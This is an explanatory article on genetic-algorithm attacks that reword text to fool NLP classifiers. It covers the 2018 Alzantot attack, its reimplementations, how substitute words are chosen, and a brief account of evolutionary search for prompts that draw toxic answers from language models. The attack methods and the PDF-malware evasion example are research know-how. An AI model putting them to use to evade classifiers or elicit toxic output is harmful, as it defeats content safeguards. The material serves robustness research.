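# Genetic Algorithms for Adversarial Text: Attacks on NLP Classifiers and Their Relation to Toxicity Search

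## Adversarial text, black-box classifiers and genetic algorithms

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into fixed categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, or favourable and unfavourable reviews. Adversarial text is writing altered so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category, although a human reader would still put it in the right one. From 2018 on, researchers produced adversarial text with genetic algorithms, a family of search methods modelled on natural selection. By 2025, others had used the same kind of search to find prompts that draw toxic answers from large language models.

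### What a classifier returns

Most classifiers return more than a label. Given a text, a classifier with K categories computes K numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, the class probabilities, and its label is the category with the largest of them. With two categories the label flips at 50%. (The word "probability" is a convention here. Nothing guarantees that a model is right about 78% of the texts to which it gives 78%.)

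*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its attack with a film review that complains of "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The classifier, an LSTM recurrent neural network, labelled the review negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack then changed five words. Two uses of "terrible" became "horrific" and the third became "horrifying", "considered" became "regarded", and "kids" became "youngsters". After these changes, the classifier labelled the review positive with 59.8% confidence. Readers may find "regarded slightly funny" awkward, but they are unlikely to mistake the review for a positive one.

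The altered review is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed to make a model misclassify it, although a human would still give it the same label. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. A program can instantly check whether the victim model's label differs from the original, but human readers have to judge whether the text is valid, meaning that it still deserves its original label. If the attack had replaced "terrible" with "wonderful", the correct label would also have changed, and the classifier would have been right.

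### Why image attacks do not carry over directly

Most of the early work on adversarial examples concerned images, and most of it used gradients. The gradient of a network's error with respect to an image gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the error. The fast gradient sign method, one of the simplest attacks, moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction:

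x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label and J the error. No single pixel changes enough for anyone to notice, but thousands of small changes that each increase the error can together change the label the classifier assigns.

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but there is no word a hundredth of the way from "terrible" to "horrific". The attacker can instead use gradients to alter word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a network. But an altered embedding usually matches no word, and replacing every word with its nearest neighbour tends to make the sentence incoherent. Alzantot and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a reader can see every change to a text, however small. An attack on text therefore has to make a few well-chosen changes instead of the many faint ones that work on images.

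HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers from the same year, shows that gradients can still guide an attack on text when the attacker has access to the model, but attackers often lack that access.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients from them. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, so they submit an input, read the output, and try again. Each submission is called a query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured by the number of queries it needs.

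Black-box access comes in two forms. With score-based access, which the film-review attack had, the attacker sees the class probabilities. This makes a large difference because the attacker can see that a change raising "positive" from 22% to 31% is progress, even though the label stays the same. With hard-label access, the attacker sees only the predicted label and cannot detect that progress.

An attacker who can see an image classifier's scores can estimate the gradient by nudging each input value up and down and watching how the scores change. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) calculate how many queries this takes against Inception-v3, which classifies colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. With three colour values per pixel and two queries per value, a single step takes 536,406 queries. Attackers have ways to reduce that number, but the method doesn't work for text because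 words are discrete and can't be changed by a small amount.

### The size of the search

What remains is to try different wordings and keep those that help. The search space, meaning all texts reachable under the allowed changes, is too large to go through one by one. Take a sentence of twenty words and suppose that each word has eight acceptable substitutes. Every position then has nine options, counting the original word, and the number of possible texts is

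9²⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

Most of these texts differ from the original nearly everywhere and would be useless to an attacker who wants the meaning to survive. So attackers cap the modification rate, the share of words that they change. If at most four of the twenty words may change, the count is the sum, for k from 0 to 4, of the ways to choose k positions times the 8ᵏ ways to fill them:

1 + 160 + 12,160 + 583,680 + 19,845,120 = 20,441,121.

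The cap shrinks the space by a factor of about 6 × 10¹¹ but still leaves 20.4 million texts for one sentence. Checking all of them at a thousand queries a second would take more than five and a half hours. A hundred-word review under the same one-in-five cap has far more variants, about 6.4 × 10³⁸.

There are only 160 single-word changes, few enough to test each one. Combinations are harder because a substitution that does little alone may matter when combined with another, and two that each help may not help together.

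### Genetic algorithms and evolution strategies

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, here several dozen altered versions of the same text, and creates new ones from the better ones. Each candidate has a fitness, which is the number that the search maximizes. In an attack with score-based access, the natural choice of fitness is the probability that the victim model assigns to the wrong label.

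Selection picks the parents of the next generation, usually at random but with better odds for fitter candidates. Weaker candidates still have some chance, which keeps the population varied. Crossover makes a child from parts of two or more parents. This is easy when the only allowed change is replacing one word with another, because the parents line up position by position. If one parent has "horrific" for "terrible" and the other has "youngsters" for "kids", the child can have both. Mutation then makes a further change to the child, either random or guided, to introduce words that neither parent had. Many versions also use elitism, which carries the best candidate unchanged into the next generation so that it isn't lost by chance.

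Genetic algorithms go back to John Holland's work in Ann Arbor in the 1960s. Evolution strategies, a related family, come from the Technical University of Berlin in the same decade. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) describes the test that established them. In June 1964, students adjusted a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow by two rules: change all the settings slightly and at random, and keep the new settings unless they are worse. This is called a (1+1) strategy because one parent competes with one child. In a (1+λ) strategy, one parent has λ children, and the best among the parent and children becomes the next parent. In a (μ+λ) strategy, μ parents and λ children compete for μ places.

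The plus sign in (μ+λ) means that parents compete with their offspring for survival, so the best candidate survives until one at least as good appears. This property is called elitism. In the comma form, (μ,λ), the parents are discarded however good they are. Beyer and Schwefel recommend the plus form for finite, discrete search spaces, such as the texts that can be made from a fixed list of substitutes.

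The boundary between the two families is not sharp. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) describes the basic (μ+λ) algorithm, which picks parents at random without regard to fitness, changes them only by mutation, and keeps the best of the parents and children. Replacing that strict cut with selection by chance and adding crossover produces a genetic algorithm.

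Researchers have long disputed how much crossover contributes. According to the building-block hypothesis, crossover helps by combining different good parts of the parents in a child. Beyer's rival explanation, genetic repair, is that crossover helps by preserving what the parents have in common, which is more likely to be useful because both parents survived selection, while harmful differences partly cancel out. In 2002, Beyer and Schwefel described the debate as still open and noted that researchers had struggled to construct even artificial problems that supported the building-block hypothesis.

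All these methods depend on a fitness that changes by degrees. Lehre and Oliveto illustrate this with two artificial problems in which the goal is to find the string of all ones among strings of zeros and ones. In OneMax, the fitness is the number of ones, so every correct change raises it. In Needle, short for needle in a haystack, the fitness is 1 for the goal and 0 for every other string. With twenty digits there are 1,048,576 strings. A (1+1) strategy solves OneMax in fewer than 200 evaluations on average, but Needle would take more than half a million on average even if the search never repeated a string, because each failed attempt rules out only that string.

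In a hard-label attack, where the attacker sees only the victim model's labels, the fitness function can reduce to Needle, with a fitness of 0 for every text the model still labels correctly and 1 for a text that fools it. The search is usually easier than that with real classifiers, because many different rewordings may fool them. But the attacker still needs another source for a graded score.

### Precursors outside text

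Evolutionary attacks on neural networks began with images. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images from scratch, using the network's confidence as the fitness. Their algorithm kept the best image for each category and mutated images from that collection. Against LeNet, which recognises handwritten digits, every run produced images within 50 generations that looked like static to people but that the network labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in a thousand categories, was harder to fool when the search changed individual pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, though 45 categories passed 99%. When the search instead evolved small programs that draw regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

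These images show that when the fitness function contains only the model's score, the search finds whatever raises that score, even if it means nothing to a person. They are not adversarial examples in the sense used above, because there was never a correct human label to preserve.

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, added the constraint that variants must keep their malicious behaviour. They started from 500 malicious PDF files that two malware detectors caught, and evolved variants by deleting, inserting and replacing parts of the files. For the detector PDFrate, which returns a score from 0 to 1 and flags files that score above 0.5, the fitness was 0.5 minus the score, so any positive value meant evasion. They also ran each variant in a sandbox, an isolated virtual machine, and gave it the lowest possible fitness if it did not show the same malicious network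 activity as the original. With a population of 48, at most 20 generations and no crossover, the search found working variants of all 500 files against both detectors. For 155 of the files, inserting one page object from a harmless PDF was enough to evade PDFrate.

A sandbox can check automatically that a malware variant is still malware. Attacks on text have no equivalent check, because no program can certify that a reworded review has kept its meaning.

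Both detectors gave Xu and colleagues a score. A year later, *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) described an evasion method that did not need a score.

It counted how many random changes a file needed before the detector's verdict flipped, and how many before the file stopped working as malware, then used those counts to compute a graded score.

A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the step towards text. In January 2018, *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) described an attack on a network that recognises one-word spoken commands. The group used a genetic algorithm because the network's first stage converts sound into spectral features, and they had no efficient way to compute a gradient through it. The attack added faint noise to 500 recordings, trying to make the network classify each one as each of nine other commands. It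 succeeded in 87% of cases within 500 iterations. Twenty-three listeners labelled 1,500 of the successful recordings; 89% of their labels were the original word, and 0.6% were the word the network reported.

*GenAttack* followed in May and targeted image classifiers. It used a full genetic algorithm, with selection by fitness, crossover, mutation and elitism, plus a clipping step that kept every pixel within a fixed distance of the original. Against Inception-v3 it needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO, the leading attack based on estimated gradients. Alzantot and colleagues also measured the value of seeing the scores. On an undefended image classifier, a rival attack with only partial access to the model's output took about 72 times as many queries as theirs. Members of the group attacked text classifiers the same year, but could not use a numerical limit on noise to keep those changes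 harmless.

Researchers have since applied the loop of variation, scoring and selection to text in two ways. Attacks on classifiers start from a text whose label is known and reword it until the victim model misclassifies it. Toxicity search evolves prompts for a language model, and a prompt's fitness is the score that a toxicity classifier gives to the model's answer. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) uses a (1+λ) strategy without crossover. *ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) uses a (μ+λ) loop with crossover, which *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) extends to parallel machines.

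## The 2018 genetic attack on sentiment and entailment classifiers

The altered film review, with its "horrific acting" and audience of "youngsters", comes from an attack that Alzantot and colleagues presented at a conference in Brussels in autumn 2018. They wanted to change as few words as possible and to use only replacements that kept the meaning and fitted the sentence. An earlier attack, from 2016, also made few changes but without regard to meaning or grammar, and they considered its output incoherent.

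### The two victim models

For the sentiment attack, Alzantot and colleagues targeted an LSTM they had trained on 25,000 IMDB film reviews. The model processed each review word by word, averaged its outputs over all the words, and labeled the review positive or negative. It correctly labeled 90% of a separate set of 25,000 test reviews.

The second task was textual entailment, in which a classifier labels how two sentences relate. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) pairs a premise, such as "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", with a hypothesis, such as "A runner wants to head for the finish line", and labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The victim model adds up the word vectors in each sentence, joins the two sums, and passes the result through three more layers, so word order within a sentence does not affect its output. Its test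 accuracy was 83%.

The attacker has score-based access to the classifier and sets a target label for each text, which is the wrong answer the search tries to produce. For reviews, the target is the opposite sentiment. For sentence pairs, the attacker tries to turn entailment into contradiction or contradiction into entailment, and may change only the hypothesis.

### Replacing one word

The attack introduces new words only through a routine called Perturb, which replaces a single word. Perturb picks the word to replace at random, with probability proportional to its number of neighbours, and never picks common articles and prepositions. A neighbour is any word within a distance of 0.5 in GloVe, a published set of word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues first adjusted these vectors by counter-fitting, which is meant to leave only synonyms close together. If "terrible" had twelve neighbours,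 "kids" six and "plot" two, and no other word had any, Perturb would pick them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

Perturb then takes the N = 8 nearest neighbours of the chosen word, leaving out any beyond the distance limit. A language model trained on a billion words of text scores each neighbour in the context of the sentence, and Perturb keeps the K = 4 with the best scores. It then queries the victim model with each of the four in the sentence and inserts the one that gives the target label the highest probability. For example, if the victim model gives a review a 22% probability of being positive, and the four candidates to replace "terrible" would change that to 24%, 31%, 27% and 21%, Perturb inserts the second.

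The order of these steps saves queries. The attacker can look up neighbours and run a language model without querying the victim model, so a call to Perturb uses four queries instead of eight.

Alzantot and colleagues describe the replacement as a word that raises the target probability, but their steps do not cover the case where none of the four words raises it. Programmers who later rebuilt the attack handled this case in different ways.

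Perturb is greedy, so it takes the best immediate gain even when a worse step now would lead to a better result later. An attacker could use it alone by calling it repeatedly on the same text. The genetic algorithm instead uses Perturb as its mutation step, which makes the method a hybrid of local search and population search, known as a memetic algorithm.

### One generation, step by step

The algorithm creates the first generation by calling Perturb on the original text S = 60 times, which gives 60 candidates, each with one word changed. Each generation then runs as follows.

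1. The algorithm queries the victim model for every candidate. A candidate's fitness F is the probability of the target label.
2. If the model gives the fittest candidate the target label, the attack has succeeded and the algorithm returns that text.
3. Otherwise the fittest candidate goes unchanged into the next generation. This is the elitism in the method.
4. For each of the other 59 places, the algorithm draws two parents. Candidate i has probability pᵢ = Fᵢ / (F₁ + F₂ + … + F₆₀) in each draw.
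5. The two parents produce a child by uniform crossover: at every position in the text, the child takes the word of one parent or the other with equal chance.
6. Perturb changes one word of the child.

The algorithm gives up after 20 generations.

Suppose a population has three candidates, A, B and C, with fitness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and that C, which is tied between the two labels, has not yet flipped the prediction. C survives as the elite, which leaves two places to fill. Because the fitness values add up to 1, each draw picks A with probability 20%, B with 30% and C with 50%.

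The algorithm can draw the same candidate twice. This happens with probability 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.38, and crossover then has no effect. The other pairings are B with C (30%), A with C (20%) and A with B (12%).

Suppose the algorithm draws B and C, where B differs from the original only in having "youngsters" for "kids", and C only in having "horrific" for the first "terrible". One child in four will have both replacements, half will have one, and the remaining quarter will have neither, so crossover is as likely to restore the original review as to combine the two changes. Perturb then changes one further word.

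This kind of selection is fairly mild. A candidate with fitness 0.3 is only one and a half times as likely to become a parent as one with fitness 0.2. Alzantot and colleagues also gave both parents equal weight in crossover, whereas in *GenAttack*, their image attack of the same year, they weighted crossover by the parents' selection probabilities.

### How many queries a run takes

Alzantot and colleagues report run times but no query counts, so the following bound is a derivation from their settings. A generation needs 60 queries for fitness and 4 for each of the 59 calls to Perturb:

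60 + 59 × 4 = 296

The first generation needs another 60 × 4 = 240 queries to create. A run that uses all 20 generations therefore takes at most

240 + 20 × 296 = 6,160

queries, or roughly 300 a generation and 6,000 a run. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021), which describes a later reimplementation, puts the cost on the order of g · p · (k + 1) for g generations, p candidates and k substitutes per word. With 20, 60 and 4 that is 6,000.

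Many of these queries are redundant. Perturb has already scored the sentence it returns, so an attacker who stores every result doesn't need to query that sentence's fitness again. Similar parents also tend to produce the same children. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), whose *TextAttack* software library rebuilds sixteen published attacks from shared parts, report that storing results made the genetic attack five times faster.

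### Results on film reviews

Alzantot and colleagues drew 1,000 test reviews that the LSTM had labelled correctly, so that the model's own mistakes would not count as successful attacks. They cut reviews to 100 words and allowed the attack to change at most 20% of the words in each. They counted an attack as a failure if it exceeded this limit or ran out of generations.

The genetic attack succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed 14.7% of the words on average. If the sample is representative, the attack would reduce the LSTM's accuracy from 90% to about 3%. Successful attacks took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics card.

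Because the search stops as soon as the label flips, the altered reviews tend to end up just past the decision boundary. In the four published examples, the LSTM's confidence in the wrong label was 51.0%, 59.8%, 59.9% and 63.0%. In the 63.0% example, the LSTM had given the original review the right label with only 50.5% confidence, and replacing "trite" with "petty" was enough to flip the label.

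To find out what the population contributes, Alzantot and colleagues also ran Perturb alone, applying it greedily to a single text. It succeeded on 52% of the reviews and changed 19% of the words. The likely reason is that Perturb picks positions at random. A single greedy run cannot undo its draws, so even positions that hardly move the score use up part of the allowance. The genetic algorithm starts with sixty draws and breeds more often from those that helped.

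That comparison does not isolate the benefit of breeding. A single greedy run that stops at 20 changed words makes about 80 queries, if each call replaces a new word, while a genetic run may make 6,000. Alzantot and colleagues do not describe restarting Perturb to give it a comparable number of attempts, and they did not test the algorithm without crossover. The gap between 52% and 97% could come largely from the extra attempts. Later researchers examined this possibility by giving different search methods the same query budget.

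### Why short hypotheses were harder

On 500 sentence pairs from SNLI, the attack succeeded 70% of the time and changed an average of 23% of the words in the hypothesis. Successful attacks took 5 seconds. Alzantot and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the short hypotheses, which average nine words.

For this task, the attack could change at most 25% of the words, or two words in a nine-word sentence. Two words out of nine is 22%, close to the reported average, which suggests that successful attacks usually needed both changes.

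The small allowance also limits the genetic algorithm to a few rounds of breeding. The first candidates have one changed word each. Crossover leaves the average number of changes about the same, and Perturb then usually adds one. A typical candidate for a nine-word hypothesis therefore has two changed words after one round and exceeds the limit after the next. In a hundred-word review, where twenty words may be changed, the number of changes can keep growing for about nineteen rounds, almost as long as the algorithm runs. By this rough count, the average of 14.7% of words changed in reviews corresponds to about fourteen rounds and about 4,000 queries.

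There are also few texts to search. The hypothesis about the runner has five words that Perturb may replace ("runner", "wants", "head", "finish" and "line"). With eight neighbours for each and at most two changes, and if no word changes twice, the number of possible texts is

1 + 5 × 8 + 10 × 8² = 681.

An attacker could test all of them with about a ninth of the queries in a full genetic run. This would also show whether the 30% of attacks that failed did so because the search missed an adversarial example or because the hypothesis had none within the limits. Alzantot and colleagues did not report such a test.

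They left out the comparison with Perturb alone for this task because, they said, it never succeeded under the limit. That seems inconsistent with their own examples. Replacing "runner" with "racer" turned an entailment, at 86% confidence, into a contradiction at 43%, and replacing "signs" with "signals" had the same effect in another pair. Perturb should find a single-word change like these whenever it draws the right word first.

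As the 43% also shows, having three labels helps the attacker, because the wrong one can win with little more than a third of the probability. In one published pair, the false entailment won with 40%.

### What the volunteers judged

Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews as positive or negative, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original review's label. Alzantot and colleagues conclude that the changes did not significantly affect how people judged the sentiment. However, they report no figure for unaltered reviews, which people also sometimes misjudge, especially when the reviews are cut to 100 words. The 7.7% of answers that did not match may therefore include ordinary misreadings as well as errors caused by the attack.

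The volunteers also compared 100 altered reviews with their originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, with a reported spread of 0.25. Alzantot and colleagues call this difference small, which seems generous because the average is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5. The volunteers apparently noticed the changes but still recognised the opinion.

Nobody checked the sentence pairs in this way, although the risk is greater there because a label can depend on a single word. One altered hypothesis has people "holding up signals of protest" instead of signs. It is debatable whether a premise about protesters with signs still entails that sentence, and if it does not, the model was right to change its answer. Later studies, including *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), asked people to rate altered texts for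 validity and naturalness.

### The failed defence

Alzantot and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. They attacked the LSTM on reviews from its training set until they had 1,000 adversarial examples, added these to the 25,000 ordinary reviews, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all of the added examples correctly, but it was no more robust than the old one when they attacked it on test reviews.

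Alzantot and colleagues take this as a sign of how varied the attack's output is. Two weaknesses in the experiment could also explain the result. The adversarial examples made up less than 4% of the training data, and they all exploited the old model's errors, while the attack on the new model could search for new ones. Alzantot and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Morris and colleagues later built a training loop that periodically regenerates the examples as the model changes, and other researchers have tested stronger defences.

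### The attack in TextAttack and OpenAttack

Many researchers have encountered this attack through software libraries such as TextAttack and OpenAttack (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2021). Both libraries cite the 2018 paper, but neither follows it exactly.

| | Alzantot and colleagues | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Maximum generations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Odds of becoming a parent | proportional to fitness | softmax, temperature 0.3 | proportional to fitness |
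| Language-model filter | keeps 4 candidates | keeps 4 candidates | none |
| Limit on changed words | 20% for reviews, 25% for hypotheses | 20% | none |
| If no candidate raises the score | unclear | tries another word | keeps the text as it was |

The softmax function, which TextAttack uses to turn scores into odds, also appears in *GenAttack*. For a temperature τ it gives candidate i the probability

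pᵢ = exp(Fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ/τ).

At τ = 0.3, softmax selects candidates with fitness 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 about 20%, 27% and 53% of the time, almost the same as proportional selection. The two rules differ more when all the scores are low, as they are at the start of an attack on a confident model. With fitness 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, proportional selection gives 12.5%, 25% and 62.5%, but softmax gives 31%, 33% and 36%, little better than random selection. This is because softmax depends on the differences between scores, which are small here, while proportional selection depends on their ratios.

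TextAttack's recipe also changes the goal by counting any wrong label as a success. This makes no difference with two labels, but it makes entailment easier to attack because "neutral" now counts too. The recipe also forbids changing the same word twice. Alzantot and colleagues state no such rule, and without one, a series of near-synonym replacements could take a word far from its original meaning. When no candidate for a word raises the score, TextAttack tries other words until one does, so the bound of four queries per child no longer holds.

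OpenAttack lets the user choose the source of replacement words. Its counter-fitted source returns up to 50 neighbours by default, according to OpenAttack's *Substitutes API*. With no language model to filter them, the algorithm tests all of them on the victim model, along with the current text. Producing 19 children can therefore take up to 19 × 51 = 969 queries. Fitness evaluation adds 20, for a maximum of 989 per generation. This is over three times the original attack's bound, although the population is only a third as large. The lack of a filter or a limit on changes also makes it easier to flip a label with text that reads badly, so a success rate from OpenAttack's default settings is not comparable with the 97% reported in 2018.

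A 2020 benchmark by Morris and colleagues shows the effect of such choices. They used a faster variant of the attack, which TextAttack recommends because the original language model is very slow. The variant also applies a stricter test of fluency, comparing each new word with the original word instead of the previous replacement. Morris and colleagues expected this to lower the success rate. Against an LSTM on IMDB, the variant succeeded on 73.0% of reviews and changed 4.0% of the words. They attacked only 100 reviews because some attacks, including the genetic one, needed more than four days for 1,000.

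The same benchmark included BERT, a larger pretrained network widely used at the time. The attack succeeded on 46.7% of IMDB reviews and 18.1% of news articles in a topic-classification task. On SNLI, it succeeded 74.9% of the time while changing 12.3% of the words. This was a better result than in 2018, even though BERT should have been a stronger model, but the looser goal may explain part of the improvement.

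Another reimplementation, described in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), succeeded on 98.6% of attacks against an LSTM on IMDB, slightly above the original figure. It uses GPT-2 as the language model, mainly to save time, and drops the distance limit of 0.5 because the limit worked poorly in this version. Much of the gap between 73.0% and 98.6% depends on how strictly an implementation screens its replacement words, so a paper that reports results for "the genetic attack" needs to state which version it ran.

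Computing demands have continued to limit the method. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) describes an adaptation with a population of 10 and at most 10 generations, because the available computers could not handle much more. Even so, each text took about 250% more time than with a greedy search.

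## How the search picks replacement words

In a genetic attack on text, a programmer can change where mutation gets its new words without changing selection, crossover or the stopping rule. Alzantot and colleagues took replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors. Other attacks look up synonyms in a thesaurus or use a language model to predict words that fit the context. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* matches words by their sememes, the smallest units of meaning in linguistics. Some mutations rewrite a whole sentence with a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that turns one text into another.

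### Why "inexpensive" is a neighbour of "expensive"

Word vectors such as GloVe are built from counts of which words occur near each other in a large body of text. This method assumes that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, but opposites do too. People write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in almost the same sentences, so the two words get almost the same vector. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić et al., 2016) lists the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive" as "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive", and the nearest neighbour of "east" as "west".

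A search that drew on these lists would systematically favour the opposites, because few changes raise the probability of the wrong label as much as a real reversal of meaning.

Counter-fitting repairs finished vectors with the help of two lists, one of antonym pairs (A) and one of synonym pairs (S). It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. It then moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three costs, where a prime marks the new position:

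- antonyms: the sum over A of max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′))
- synonyms: the sum over S of d(u′, w′)
- preservation: the sum over original neighbours i and j of max(0, d(i′, j′) − d(i, j))

If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start at a distance of 0.2, they add 0.8 to the antonym cost. They add nothing once their vectors are at right angles, which is a distance of 1. The preservation cost rises when original neighbours move further apart, so "pricey" tends to move with "expensive".

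Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. A run took less than two minutes on a laptop. The neighbours of "expensive" became "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a test that compares vectors with human rankings of word similarity, the rank correlation for GloVe rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Using only antonyms from the lexicon WordNet raised it to 0.52, and using only synonyms raised it to 0.46, so most of the gain came from pushing opposites apart.

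The lists still contain unsuitable substitutes, such as the verb "afford", and "London" and "BBC" among the new neighbours of "British". Mrkšić and colleagues wanted vectors for dialogue systems that have to distinguish cheap restaurants from expensive ones, so they had no reason to guarantee that every neighbour could replace the original word. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017), which proposes a successor method, also criticises counter-fitting for moving pairs of words together or apart without considering their resulting positions relative to other words.

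### Meaning drift

Even a perfect list of neighbours would not keep a text's meaning intact over many generations. Perturb, the mutation step of the 2018 attack, looks up the neighbours of whatever word currently stands in the text, which may itself be a replacement. Take this invented chain:

terrible → fearsome → formidable → impressive

Each replacement is defensible in some context, but together they have turned "terrible acting" into "impressive acting". Selection makes this drift worse than it would be in a random walk, because a step towards praise raises the probability of a positive label, which makes the child carrying it more likely to be chosen as a parent.

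*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) measured how far such chains can reach. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the links between counter-fitted neighbours connected 19,122 words into a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so the attack can never replace them.

Even where a chain exists, an attack may not follow it to the end. If all vectors have length 1, the attack's distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. Counter-fitting aims for 90 degrees between listed antonyms, so getting from one to the other would take at least four steps. Suppose that fifty words of a review are equally likely to be replaced, and that a line of descent goes through fourteen mutations, the rough average estimated earlier for the 2018 experiment. Some word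 is then picked at least twice in about 87% of cases, at least three times in about 12%, and at least four times in less than 1%. On this estimate, a full reversal between listed antonyms is rare in long texts, but words two steps from the original are common.

Short texts are more exposed to repeated replacement of the same words. The modification rate counts a changed word once, however many times the attack has replaced it. The limit allows only two changed words in a nine-word hypothesis, so after several generations the candidates still within it are those in which Perturb has repeatedly replaced words at the same positions.

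Jia and colleagues needed a fixed set of texts against which to test a defence, so they removed the problem by computing the candidate words from the original sentence. Before the search starts, each position gets a list of at most eight neighbours of its original word. Mutation draws only from that list and may not replace a word twice. Crossover copies words between parents at the same position, so it cannot introduce words from outside the list either. Every word in every generation is therefore either the original or one of its listed neighbours. The lists also save time because the language model does not have to score every replacement again in each generation. The search space is still very large, with a median of 10³¹ possible texts for an IMDB review.

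The resulting text is slightly less fluent. TextAttack's version of this method uses a language model to check each replacement against the original text, so it can miss two replacements that each suit the original sentence but don't fit together.

Wang, Jin and He (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Word Level*, by contrast, deliberately allowed repeated replacement. They say that the 2018 attack replaces each position only once. Jia and colleagues disagree, and the published description of Perturb supports them because it contains no such limit. Wang and colleagues argue that a ban on repeats prevents the search from undoing a bad replacement or reaching a useful synonym just outside the list. Their Improved Genetic Algorithm lets a position change up to λ times, including back to the original word.

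It reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB reviews to 0.9%, compared with 7.1% for the 2018 attack. Wang and colleagues also changed the crossover and mutation steps, so repeats may not explain the whole improvement. The cap limits only the number of steps, and two can be enough to turn "terrible" into "formidable", although Wang and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that the new word is still a synonym.

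### Words predicted from context

Vector neighbours and thesaurus entries also depend on the word alone and ignore the sentence around it. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", a synonym lookup may offer "broke". Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) give this example in *BAE* and suggest "terrible" instead, which fits the sentence.

The BAE attack gets its candidate words from BERT, a network trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. BAE first ranks the words in the sentence by how much deleting each one lowers the victim model's confidence in the correct label. Starting with the top-ranked word, it hides the word and takes BERT's 50 most likely replacements. It discards those that are a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much, and queries the victim model with the rest. If several flip the label, BAE keeps the one that leaves the sentence most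 similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the victim model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. BAE doesn't maintain a population of candidate sentences or revisit earlier replacements.

BERT predicts words without access to the hidden one, so a fluent replacement can change the sentence's meaning. In "the food was good", for example, "bad" fits the gap as well as "good" and is the same part of speech. BAE checks for changes in meaning with a sentence encoder, a network that represents a whole sentence as one vector, and rejects any text whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8.

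BAE can also insert words, for example changing "This film" to "This lovely film". Insertion would complicate the uniform crossover used in the 2018 attack, because the words in parents of different lengths would not line up position by position.

Garg and Ramakrishnan compared BAE with TextFooler, an attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* TextFooler also replaces words one after another but takes the replacements from counter-fitted word vectors. On short film reviews, TextFooler lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 30.7%. BAE lowered it to 44.1% with replacements alone and to 19.2% when it also inserted words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that BAE's replacements were weak because the BERT model that predicted them started from the same parameters as the classifier, so the new words hardly changed the classifier's internal representations.

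BAE's sentences read better, though. TextFooler turned "This film offers many delights and surprises" into "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE turned it into "This movie offers enough delights and surprises".

In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) kept the original word in the sentence when using BERT to predict replacements. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well predict "dog". Keeping the word visible makes the predictions stay closer to it, and a single pass through the network supplies candidates for every position. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues also used a dictionary to filter out antonyms, because BERT does not separate them from synonyms. They concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant. In one altered film review, "inordinately" replaced "highly" in "highly recommend".

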